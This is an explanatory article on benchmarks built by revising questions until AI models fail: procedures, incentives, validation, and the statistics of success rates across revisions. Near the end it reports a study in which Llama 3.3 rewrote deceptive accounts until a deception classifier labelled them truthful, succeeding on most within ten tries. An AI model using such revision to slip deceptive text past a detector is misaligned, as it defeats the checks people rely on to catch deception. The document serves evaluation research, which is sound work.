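# Benchmarks built by revising questions until AI models fail

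## What does it mean to build a benchmark against a model?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models' abilities. People often write or gather the questions without checking how any model answers them. In a smaller group of benchmarks, someone drafts a question, looks at how a model answers it, and revises the question until the model gets it wrong. The finished set is therefore hard for that model. It is much less clear whether the set is also hard for other models, and whether a low score reflects a missing ability or just bad questions.

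### Items, scores and what a score estimates

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. It comes with a reference answer that the item's writer believes is correct, or with a grading rule if more than one answer is acceptable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 2,500 items from nearly 1,000 subject experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer, such as the number of paired tendons that a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. A model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly, so 430 correct answers out of 500 is 86%.

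That 86% can be read as the model's accuracy on exactly these 500 items or as an estimate of its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Most readers of a score want the generalized figure. If the 500 items are a random draw from the wider population, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points, and the model's generalized accuracy probably lies between 83% and 89%. Without random sampling, the same calculation still produces an interval, but not a valid one for generalized accuracy.

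People usually go further and interpret the score as a measure of an ability, such as reasoning or coding. *Validity*, a measurement textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats this as a separate and larger inference that adding more items cannot justify. Its example is a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are those whose training data included the site, and the scores reflect memorized solutions.

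Building a benchmark against a model changes how items are sampled, even before we consider which abilities they test. Items are included because a model failed them, so that model's score no longer estimates its accuracy on the population the items came from. Bowman makes the general point in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that making a dataset harder does not make it more representative. Representativeness is valuable, so anyone who gives it up by building this way needs a reason.

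### Why benchmarks wear out

People usually build a benchmark against a model because existing benchmarks have saturated, meaning the best models all score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Meta AI (2020) noted that models reached human-level scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks from early 2018, in less than a year, and soon did the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. By the time Humanity's Last Exam came out, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that models had once found difficult.

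In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is across 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level observed on it. If the scores are close together but low, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. Their definition doesn't include human performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another.

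The paper measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the gap is small relative to its standard error. The standard error calculation uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The formula treats the benchmark as if it had 100 items, so the standard error of the gap is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which the paper classes as high. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, the index would be close to zero.

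On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on the number of items used in the formula. With all 10,000 items, the two-point gap in the example would be five times its standard error and the index would drop to almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also measures only how close the leading models' scores are, so a benchmark on which they all do equally badly can score high too. The study gives good support for the ordering and for the general finding that many benchmarks no longer separate the top models well.

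It is harder to say which design choices help. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set, with larger sets less saturated. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the comparison is uncertain because the types of curation differed so much in age. Keeping the test items private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. Akhtar and colleagues recommend collecting new items against current models as one way to refresh a benchmark, but their argument is qualitative, and none of their six hypotheses tests it.

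Building a benchmark against a model makes it hard at the start. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared, the models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. So a fixed set of such items may not stay hard for long. Meta AI called its own approach "impossible to saturate", but that claim depends on people continually adding new batches of items collected against newer models.

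### One question, three methods

Human revision is one of three ways to make items harder for a model, and writers often call all three "adversarial". An invented item shows how they differ. A library lends books for 21 days, counting from the day after the loan, and Maya borrows one on Sunday 1 March. When is it due? The reference answer is 22 March, and a capable model gets it right.

In human revision, the writer sees the model's answer, perhaps with its working. Here the working is a plain addition, 1 plus 21, so the writer moves the loan to Sunday 22 March to make it run past the end of the month. The model allows for the 31 days of March and answers 12 April, again correctly. Calendar arithmetic alone is evidently not hard enough, so the writer adds a rule that the library is closed on Mondays and does not count them. The model takes 12 April, adds a day for each of the three Mondays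 in between, and answers 15 April. The right answer is 16 April, because the added days run over Monday 13 April. This version goes into the benchmark. A revision is a changed version that the writer submits after a correct answer, so this item took two revisions. The model it had to defeat is called the target model.

Adversarial filtering removes questions without rewording them. A curator starts with an existing pool of, say, 5,000 calendar questions, has a model answer all of them, and deletes the ones it gets right. Both of the easier library questions are deleted. The Monday question is in the benchmark only if someone had already written it for the pool.

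A well-documented variant is the algorithm AFLite, from *WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of commonsense questions. Its developers trained a language model on 6,000 of their 53,000 instances and used it to convert the other 47,000 into numerical representations, which AFLite then used to choose which instances to discard. Unlike earlier filtering methods, AFLite did not require retraining the language model at every step. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes the aim as removing instances with artifacts, accidental regularities in the data that give the answer away. This differs somewhat from finding questions that a particular chatbot fails.

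Automatic perturbation changes the wording by rule and tries to keep the answer the same. A program might misspell "library", shorten "when is" to "when's", or insert a sentence about a film that Maya's brother borrowed on 9 March. The due date is still 22 March, so a model that now gives another date has been misled by the change in wording. The method takes little effort, but its range is limited. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) applied a sentence-paraphrasing network to paragraph-length quiz questions, and only 3% of the results were valid paraphrases.

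Only revision lets the writer see the model's answer and adapt the question to it. Wallace and colleagues describe how one author revised a question about Johannes Brahms. The draft named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown the composer some pieces, and the quiz system identified Brahms almost at once. The author noticed that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and instead described him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The system then guessed Chopin. A later clue, "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", let the system identify Brahms again, so the author translated the title into German.

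A filter could have kept such a question but not produced it. Revision has the advantage that the writer can keep searching after a fixed pool runs out. But the content of the question then depends on how one system behaves, and a determined writer can steer towards a quirk of that system as easily as towards a real difficulty. In *Trick Me If You Can*, for example, putting a title into German defeats a system that matches English strings, but it is not obvious that this tests any more knowledge of music. The guidelines of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, are meant to exclude such quirks. They rule out questions that models fail through a trivial misreading, such as taking a variable called π for the number.

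All of this also applies when the writer is a model. In *AdversaBench* (2026), one model alters a starting prompt, a target model responds, and other models judge the response, for up to five iterations. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) imitates a human writer more closely. It has a model list the shortcuts that let other models solve a problem and recommend the one edit most likely to block them all. The model must also flag any shortcut that is part of the core task, since rewording can't remove it. Although these systems are automatic, they are closer to revision than to perturbation, because each new version depends on what the previous one revealed.

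### From quiz questions to Humanity's First Exam

The quiz project of 2018–19 is an early example of the full procedure. Its 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions while an interface displayed a system's current guesses. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) applied the idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, and repeated it over three rounds with stronger models each time. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described a web platform where people look for examples that a target model gets wrong and another person gets right. In January 2025, Humanity's Last Exam applied the approach to specialist academic knowledge, rejecting questions that leading models could already answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) used questions that people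 find easy, and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries.

The two exams rely more on selection than the earlier projects do. Phan and colleagues did encourage contributors to change a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, whereas Kelly and colleagues describe pass-or-fail requirements for each candidate question.

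### Two meanings of "verifier"

Each of these procedures needs something to attempt the item and something to judge the result, and researchers use "verify" for both. Phan and colleagues tested questions on leading models to "verify" their difficulty, and later had another model, o3-mini, "verify" whether answers were correct. Nie and colleagues use people as verifiers, who check that the writer's label is right. In *VeriMath* (2026), a system that generates school mathematics questions, the verifier is a model that solves each new question to check the official answer.

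These jobs can go wrong in different ways, so they need different names. The target model is the model that must get an item wrong. The verifier is the answer key, human checker or grading model that decides whether the target model's answer is wrong. Validation is the check, by other people, that an accepted item is clear and its reference answer is right. Nie and colleagues' human verifiers do validation in this sense, and *VeriMath* uses a model to attempt the same check.

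In the library example, the target model answered 15 April, and the verifier was an answer key that said 16 April. If the writer had also overlooked the last Monday, the key would have said 15 April and the model's wrong answer would have been marked correct. The writer would then have kept revising the question until the model's answer differed from the key, possibly because the writer had miscounted again. In that case, a correct answer would have entered the benchmark as a model failure, and only validation could have caught the error.

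## How is an item written, revised and accepted?

Most of these projects begin with a brief from the organisers describing the kind of question they want. The writer then drafts a question, tests it on the target model and revises it until the model fails or a stopping rule applies, such as a maximum number of tries. If the model fails, other people validate the question, and the organisers accept it, return it for changes or discard it.

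Projects differ in how much of the model's behaviour the writer sees, when the writer must stop revising, and what the writer is paid for. These choices influence which questions end up in the benchmark.

### Quizbowl: editing with the model's guesses in view

In Quizbowl, a quiz competition for school and university teams, a moderator reads a paragraph-long question aloud and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The clues start obscure and end with a giveaway, so the player who knows the most should answer first. Wallace and colleagues recruited writers from the Quizbowl community, who already knew these conventions. The writers' task was to write a normal question that people could answer by the end, but that a question-answering system would get wrong or answer as late as possible.

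The writer chooses an answer and starts typing the question. Next to the text, the interface lists the target system's top five guesses. If the top guess is right, the interface also marks the point in the question where the system first ranked that answer highest. It highlights the words that most influenced the guess. One of the two target systems is a search engine, and its highlights show which words matched stored text. The other is a neural network, and its highlights show an estimate of how much the network's confidence would fall without each word. All of this updates as the writer types.

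In one published edit, a writer starts with a question about the shapes that a plane makes when it cuts through "a namesake solid", including the ellipse and the parabola. The search system correctly answers "conic section", and the interface highlights "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaces those examples with a description of the solid, "whose area is given by one-third Pi r squared times height", and the system then answers "sphere". The new description is wrong, because the formula gives a cone's volume, not its area. Most players would probably still work out the answer, but a writer who is concentrating on the model can easily damage a question without noticing.

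Writers had no time limit and did not have to make the system fail. One writer, working on a question about the politician Huey Long, replaced a clue about a South American war with one about the people who endorsed Long's campaign. The system still answered correctly, so the writer replaced the name of one supporter, Charles Coughlin, with "a Catholic priest and radio show host". When the system answered correctly again, the writer stopped revising and submitted the question. The finished set therefore includes some questions that the target system can answer.

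The writers worked in two rounds. In the first, they all wrote against the search system. The researchers then trained both the search system and the neural network on a larger collection of about 110,000 questions, and in the second round writers could choose either one. Over the two rounds, they wrote 807 questions against the search system and 406 against the neural network.

To validate the questions, Wallace and colleagues first filtered out repeats, vulgar text and questions of unsuitable length. They mixed 60 of the new questions with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 90% of the new questions right and 84% of the championship questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier, with 42% of the text still unread, compared with 28% for the championship questions. This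 is good evidence that the writers had not simply made the questions harder for everyone, although the test covered only 60 of the 1,213 new questions.

Live matches between people and computers provided a further check, because a question that nobody could answer would have stood out even if it had looked fine to an editor. The organisers awarded prizes for the questions used in these matches. A system from the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but a human team of similar strength beat it 300–30 on 40 questions written against the search system. At a second event, seven human teams played against computers on more than 400 questions that targeted the neural network, and the humans won every match.

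### Adversarial NLI: a set label and a limited number of tries

Adversarial NLI gives the writer much less freedom. Nie and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each worker a short passage and a target label. The label was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The worker had to write a sentence that fit the label, given the passage, but that the model labeled differently. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label.

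In an invented example, the passage is: "The museum opened in 1931 in a former tram depot. It closed for repairs at the end of 2004 and reopened in spring 2008." The target label is "definitely incorrect".

- **Version 1:** "The museum opened in a former church." The model gives "definitely incorrect" a probability of 97%, which is right. The sentence contradicts the passage almost word for word, so the writer looks for something less direct.
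- **Version 2:** "Repairs kept the museum shut for less than a year." The model now has to compare two dates. It is still right, but the probability falls to 84%, which suggests that dates are a promising direction.
- **Version 3:** "Visitors could walk round the museum on its 75th birthday." The model has to add 75 to 1931 and notice that 2006 falls within the closure. It gives "neither" 61% and "definitely incorrect" only 30%, so it is wrong.

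The worker then explains why the model might have failed, which completes the job. If the model keeps getting the label right, the worker must stop after five tries in the first round or ten in later rounds.

The model's label may differ from the target label only because the writer's sentence doesn't fit the target, so two verifiers label the sentence independently. If both choose the target label, the item is valid. If only one does, a third verifier decides. If two verifiers agree on a different label, they overrule the writer, and the item can only go into the training data. If no two verifiers agree, the researchers discard the item.

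Suppose the writer had tried "The museum was closed only briefly." Some people would call this definitely incorrect because the closure lasted more than three years, while others would say it depends on what counts as brief for a museum. The model may well answer "neither", and the sentence could still be accepted with two votes out of three. The procedure catches most plain mistakes, but a vague sentence has a reasonable chance of getting through.

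The test set contains 3,200 items from three rounds, all confirmed model errors. Sentences that the model labelled correctly go into the training set, which has about 163,000 items. Some workers' sentences appear only in the test set, so that a model can't do well just by learning the habits of particular writers.

Nie and colleagues replaced the target model between rounds. The first was BERT, a language model from Google, trained on existing inference data. For the second round they used RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added the first round's data to its training. They trained several copies with different random starting points and picked one at random for each try, so that writers would not exploit the weaknesses of a single copy. A revised sentence may therefore be tested on a different copy from the one that solved the previous version, so some failures will be due to the change of copy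 as well as the change of wording. The third round added the second round's data to the training and included passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

### Humanity's Last Exam: from 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, accepted submissions from anyone. The call for submissions, the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, asked for original questions with answers that other experts would accept. The questions could not be publicly available, and topics such as chemical weapons and virology were not allowed. Writers also had to supply a detailed solution.

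The submission form tested each question on AI models. Cesare Ardito, a mathematician with two questions in the exam, described the process in a blog post. The writer typed the question and the answer separately, and the form sent the question to three basic models. If all three got it wrong, the form sent it to two more advanced models. If both also got it wrong, the writer could submit the question. The writer could also read the models' attempts.

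Ardito began with group theory questions that a good undergraduate could solve, and the models solved them too. Master's-level questions usually got past the basic models, but OpenAI's o1 answered most of them straight away. Ardito then turned to a PhD specialism, modular representation theory, and asked for calculations that relied on obscure theorems. The models still worked out many of the answers, but some questions got through. Ardito thought these were less common than the earlier questions, but not necessarily harder. No question on Galois theory, a much more popular subject, beat all the models. Ardito could find no record of the failed drafts, so this account relies on memory and old tweets.

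Phan and colleagues required every model to fail a question with a short exact answer, but allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. If five models guessed at random between five options, requiring all of them to fail would accept about 33% of questions, while allowing one correct answer would accept about 74%. sweenesm, in *sweenesm's shortform*, recalls probably not submitting either of two multiple-choice questions until all the models had failed, although the rule didn't require this.

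If a question had an exact answer, one model answering correctly was enough to block it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how several models would often fail while one still got the answer right. GPT-4o judged the responses automatically by comparing them with the writer's answer. Because this matching sometimes rejected a correct response, human reviewers were instructed to double-check that the models had been wrong.

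The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors also published the paper in *Nature*, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). This version gives the numbers at each stage. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions that the models failed. Expert reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers took the 2,500 public questions and a separate private set. Queen Mary University of London's *EECS researchers win prestigious AI benchmark competition* calls the 70,000 "submitted questions", but they were attempts, and a writer who tested four versions of one idea presumably added four to the total. The university also gives the size of the exam as 3,000 questions, which was correct at the first release. The organisers later removed some after error reports, audits and a check for answers that were easy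 to find online.

In the first stage of review, people with graduate degrees in the subject scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent the writer comments. Each question received one to three reviews, and the writer could revise it in response. In the second stage, the organisers and a group of reviewers chosen for their careful work reviewed the question again, along with the earlier comments. Their scale had a separate score for easy questions that models happened to get wrong, including ones whose only difficulty was a very large calculation. The organisers made the final decision.

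Reviewers did not have to check the full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. They mainly judged whether a question was clear, difficult and within the guidelines, and whether its answer looked plausible. For a question that an expert might need hours to solve, this is a much weaker check than Adversarial NLI's, where verifiers answer the item themselves. Phan and colleagues cite the five-minute limit as their reason for asking the public to report errors after the release.

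The prize fund was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Another contributor's web page lists 14 accepted questions, many on computational game theory, so a writer could return to a productive area several times.

### What earns money

All three projects reward questions that people have checked, but the rewards encourage writers to work differently. Adversarial NLI paid Mechanical Turk workers a standard rate, which rose in later rounds, and a bonus for each model error that the verifiers confirmed. These workers do best by finding a reliable trick and moving on to the next passage. Someone hoping for $5,000 from Humanity's Last Exam has more reason to spend several days on one question.

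In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues made question writing a game. Players write a yes/no question or a statement, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", then see the AI's answer and mark it right or wrong. A player who beats the AI earns 5 points, plus 4 for each of two suggested phrases used in the question. If the AI is right, the player gets 3 points. Other players then check the question, and its writer loses 3 points if it is rejected, or 2 if the final answer differs from the writer's. Players receive $4.40 for every 300 points, so a question earns at most about 19 cents.

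These rules give players little reason to keep revising a question that the AI gets right, since they can collect the 3 points and write another. The penalties are also quite small. A bad question that beats the AI and uses both phrases still earns 10 points after the deduction, compared with 3 for a good question that the AI answers correctly. The researchers therefore excluded every question from players who had 30% or more of their questions thrown out. They also retrained the AI five times, so that players could not rely on the same trick for long. Of the 144,682 questions that players wrote, 14,343 made it into the benchmark.

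Small changes to the game seemed to affect what people wrote. When Talmor and colleagues began showing players how often they beat the AI, the average rate rose from 27% in the previous ten days to 35% in the next ten. Later they introduced the 3-point penalty and daily notices about rejected questions. Checkers then agreed with the question writers more often, by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions also became easier, with the accuracy of a large model outside the game rising from 66% to almost 70%. These before-and-after comparisons had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. The second comparison fits the explanation that players became more cautious about difficult questions once mistakes lost them points.

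None of these schemes pays according to how much easier a question is for people than for models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, tried this in a successor to the Quizbowl project. They scored each question with the formula

μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, and δ is the disagreement among expert humans. The value of κ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of answering correctly and skilled models have a 30% chance, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.9. The score is 0.5 / 1.1 × 1.9, or 0.86. If the people's chance falls to 35% and nothing else changes, the score falls to 0.09, even though the question is just as hard for the models.

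*How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) tested 184 edited questions from the same project, and no human team or machine answered 73 of them correctly. A scheme that rewards model failures would give those questions full credit, and this formula addresses that problem. But its score requires answers from many people, so writers learn it only after the competition and cannot use it while revising.

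### What writers change

Wallace and colleagues examined the edit histories of 100 Quizbowl questions and sorted the changes into six types. The percentages for the types add up to more than 100 because some questions had changes of several types.

| Change | Share | Example | What the question now requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | Describing a person's job instead of giving the name | Largely the same knowledge |
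| New clue | 26% | A critic's comment on the price of eggs in the play *The Little Foxes* | Rarer knowledge |
| Several reasoning steps | 25% | Asking whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech | The same facts, plus the link between them |
| Combining familiar clues | 15% | Identifying the Native American leader Tecumseh from his brother and the battle where he died | The same facts, plus the link between them |
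| Distractor | 7% | Mentioning a film appearance in a question about Bill Clinton | The same knowledge, plus ignoring a false lead |
| Logic or calculation | 5% | "One hundred fifty more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae" | The same fact, plus arithmetic |

Whether a revised question still tests the right skill depends on what the benchmark is supposed to test. Asking the model to add 150 to the number of Spartans is reasonable in a test of reasoning, but it makes a history question partly a test of arithmetic. Clear paraphrases are the safest changes, because anyone who knew the answer before should still know it. Adding options to a multiple-choice question is also fairly safe, since it mainly makes guessing less likely to succeed.

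Revisions that make a question depend on rarer facts are harder to judge, because the question still tests knowledge of the subject but covers a different part of it. Ardito switched from questions on standard algebra to questions on a small research area because the models failed there. If many writers do the same, the benchmark will contain more obscure topics than a typical exam in the field, and a low score will be a weaker measure of how well a model knows the central material.

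Vague or odd wording is the worst way to make a question harder, because the added difficulty doesn't test anything useful. In the project that Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber describe, some writers used such wording when the models were hard to beat. One asked for a film featuring one of the "most popular and well-known icons in video games", which is a matter of opinion. Experienced writers did better, with 57% of trivia experts' questions judged acceptable, compared with 38% of college students' questions.

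It is sometimes unclear whether the wording is a trick. In one Adversarial NLI passage, Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing". In the writer's sentence, which is labelled "definitely incorrect", he gave "some of the information". Both verifiers agreed with the label, because people who say "some" usually mean "not all". In strict logic, though, someone who gave all of it also gave some of it. The item fairly tests whether a model understands a convention of everyday speech, but that is different from testing whether it can follow an argument.

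Writers also adapt as the target model changes. In a sample of 500 items from each round, Nie and colleagues found that the share involving reasoning about numbers and dates fell from 38% in the first round to 32% in the second and below 20% in the third. Inferences from word meanings, such as synonyms, became more common. The first two rounds used the same kind of Wikipedia passage, so the small drop between them may reflect the stronger model. The larger drop in the third round coincides with the new sources, many of which contain fewer dates.

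Reviewers may reject a question that models fail if it is difficult in the wrong way. A post on Economist Writing Every Day describes a question about hyperfactorials, which the author's son suggested (the hyperfactorial of 3 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³, or 108). Every model failed, even with fairly small numbers, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. Reviewers' changes can also make a question easier for the models. The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam told reviewers to correct the formatting of mathematical notation and to replace images with text where possible, and noted that models often got questions right afterwards. The organisers will therefore only find out whether a question is still difficult if they run the models on the corrected version.

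## How does the success rate change as revisions accumulate?

A writer who can revise a question ten times will make the target model fail more often than one who gets a single try, even if the revisions are no better than the first draft. So a claim that people easily wrote questions a model failed means little unless we know how many versions they could submit.

Two rates describe the process. The cumulative success rate, F(k), is the share of items that have defeated the target model by the k-th version. The per-revision success rate, h(k), is the share that defeat it at version k, among the items that had not done so before. Version 1 is the first draft, so version k comes after k − 1 revisions. If 20 of 100 first drafts defeat the model, and 16 of the other 80 questions succeed at version 2, then h(2) is 16/80, or 20%, and F(2) is 36%. An item is still undefeated after k versions only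 if every one of them failed, so

F(k) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

### If the writer learns nothing

Suppose every version has the same chance q of defeating the model, whatever the writer has already tried. The formula becomes

F(k) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.2, 20% of items succeed by the first version, 67% by the fifth and 89% by the tenth. If the writer never gives up, items need 1/q = 5 versions on average. More than half succeed by the fourth, but a few take much longer.

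The writer in this example has learned nothing, so the tenth version is no harder for the model than the first, and the per-revision success rate stays at 20%. The cumulative rate can never fall, so a rising curve is not evidence that the writer is improving. We need to look at the per-revision rate to tell whether they are.

### What bends the curve

Writers learn from the model's answers, which raises the chance that each new revision makes the model fail. But that chance also falls over time, because the questions that are easiest to turn into failures drop out first and leave the ones the model handles best.

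The rate can fall in this way without any writer getting worse. Suppose half the items have a 35% chance of success at every version and the other half have a 5% chance. The first-version rate is still 20%. But after four versions, about four in five of the remaining items come from the harder half, so the success rate is only 10% at the fifth version. It falls to 6% by the tenth.

| Share of items that have succeeded | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 10 |
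|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20% chance every time | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| Half the items at 35%, half at 5% | 20% | 34% | 56% | 69% |
| Chance starts at 20% and rises 2 points per version | 20% | 38% | 75% | 97% |

Differences between items lower the cumulative success rate. The chance that an item survives k revisions, (1 − q)^k, is convex in q, so its average over unequal items is at least as large as its value at the average q, and more items survive. Differences between writers also lower the rate, because the best writers finish early and weaker writers produce most of the later versions.

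The success rate can drop sharply after the first attempt. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that labels written accounts of personal events as truthful or deceptive. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, tried to rewrite each account so that its label changed but its meaning did not. They had up to ten versions and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. Llama made 53.8% of the deceptive accounts pass as truthful at the first attempt and 90.6% within ten. If the first-attempt rate had continued, practically all of them would have passed. Instead, each later version succeeded, on average, for about 16% of the accounts still labelled deceptive. Some accounts were evidently much harder to disguise than others, though Llama may also have run out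 of useful changes.

The success rate per revision can also stay flat while the writers learn, because their learning can offset the effect of early departures. In the example with two kinds of items, the rate at version 2 falls to 17% if the writers learn nothing. If they improve enough to raise every item's chance of success by about a sixth, the rate returns to 20%, and the data look exactly like the no-learning baseline.

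### Submitting the same question again

Some successes may be due to chance rather than the revisions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Suppose a model gets each first draft wrong 10% of the time. Submitting the same draft five times would produce at least one wrong answer for 41% of questions, and submitting it ten times would do so for 65%. If writers who revise their questions reach 67% by the fifth version, their revisions account for only 26 of those percentage points.

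The right control for k versions is therefore k submissions of the unchanged first draft, with the same model, settings and verifier. This is cheap because it needs no writers. The control has to be run, because its result can't be calculated from the average failure rate alone. If half the drafts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, the average is 10%, but five submissions defeat the model on only 34% of questions, compared with 41% if every draft failed 10% of the time. Because both conditions use the same items, a difference between the two curves can't come from one set being easier. If the verifier is a grading model that sometimes rejects correct answers, the control includes those mistakes too.

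Some benchmarks select questions by testing models on them repeatedly. For Humanity's First Exam, five models each tried every candidate starting question four times, and one failure in those 20 tries was enough for the question to qualify. If every model answered a question correctly 97% of the time and the tries were independent, the question would still qualify 46% of the time.

If a target model always gives the same output for the same text, resubmitting an unchanged item achieves nothing, so the useful comparison is with rewording that has no particular aim. Pfründer and colleagues made this comparison by asking Llama to paraphrase each account once, with a prompt that did not mention truth or deception. After this paraphrasing, 35.4% of the deceptive accounts passed as truthful, about two-thirds of the 53.8% that passed when Llama was trying to deceive the classifier. One reason the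 rate was so high without that aim is that the experiment used only accounts that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so almost any change was likely to reduce that confidence. A benchmark could make a similar comparison by having some writers revise their questions without seeing the model's answers.

### Tries per success in two large projects

In Adversarial NLI, a try is one sentence that a worker writes for a given passage and label. The next try may change a few words or be a completely new sentence, so not every try is a revision in the strict sense. Nie and colleagues give these figures for the three rounds:

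| Round | Limit on tries | Sentences the model got wrong, before checking | Errors that verifiers confirmed, as a share of all sentences | Tries: mean / median | Mean time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 / 2 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 10 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 / 4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 / 4 | 284 seconds |

The mean number of tries is close to one divided by the unchecked error rate, which gives 3.4, 6.0 and 5.7. This resembles the no-learning baseline but is weak evidence for that baseline. If the count includes tries on passages where the writer gave up, total tries divided by total errors equals one over the error rate, however the success rate changes across revisions.

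The medians are a slightly better test of whether the success rate stayed constant. Constant rates of 29.7%, 16.6% and 17.5% would produce the reported medians of 2, 4 and 4. But medians are usually whole numbers here, so many other curves would produce the same ones. It is also not entirely clear what the figures count, because the paper's table heading refers to tries per verified example, while the text refers to tries per passage. The data are therefore consistent with writers learning either nothing or a little from one try to the next.

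The limit on tries strongly affects the cumulative success rate. If the chance of success per try is constant within each round, writers in the first round would find an apparent error for 83% of passages within their five tries, and writers in the second round for 84% within ten. The two target models therefore look equally easy to defeat by cumulative rate, even though the chance of success per try fell by nearly half between rounds.

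The success rate depends on whether it counts all apparent errors or only those that verifiers confirmed. Verifiers confirmed 62% of apparent errors in the first round but only about half in later rounds. Writers needed about 5.5 tries per confirmed error in the first round and about 12 in the second.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to questions about photographs. One question asks how many cartoon drawings there are on a cat's tie. The correct answer is four, but the three models shown with this example answered one, one and two. Writers judged whether the target model's answer was wrong, and other workers then checked their judgments. Writers could stop once they had one success or had asked ten questions, and they could skip a photograph after three failures. A confirmed success took an average of 5.25 tries (median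 4) and just under four minutes.

The paper also reports a confirmed error rate of 37.7% (28,522 out of 75,669). Sheng and colleagues compare this with 9.5% for Adversarial NLI as a whole and suggest that models are much easier to defeat on images. The 9.5% is a rate per try, but the 37.7% probably isn't, because 28,522 successes at 5.25 tries each would take about 150,000 tries, twice the denominator. One success every 5.25 tries is a rate of about 19%.

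The tries and times suggest a much smaller difference between the tasks. Adversarial NLI averaged 5.7 tries and 283 seconds over its three rounds, against 5.25 tries and 226 seconds for the photographs. Even this comparison is rough, because the two projects may have counted tries differently and writers could skip the hardest photographs.

### Practice across questions

Writers may also improve with practice, so that their later questions succeed more often than their earlier ones. This is different from improving a single question through revision, and to detect it we need to compare either rounds or sessions in which a writer works on several questions. Comparing rounds is harder if the target model changes between them, because the success rate then depends on both the writers' skill and the model's.

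In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe how they wrote questions for a competition. Each team wrote 100 questions about short passages, and a fixed model had to answer by selecting words from the passage. In sessions with a single annotator, the share of questions that defeated the model rose from 0% to 44%, 50% and 61%.

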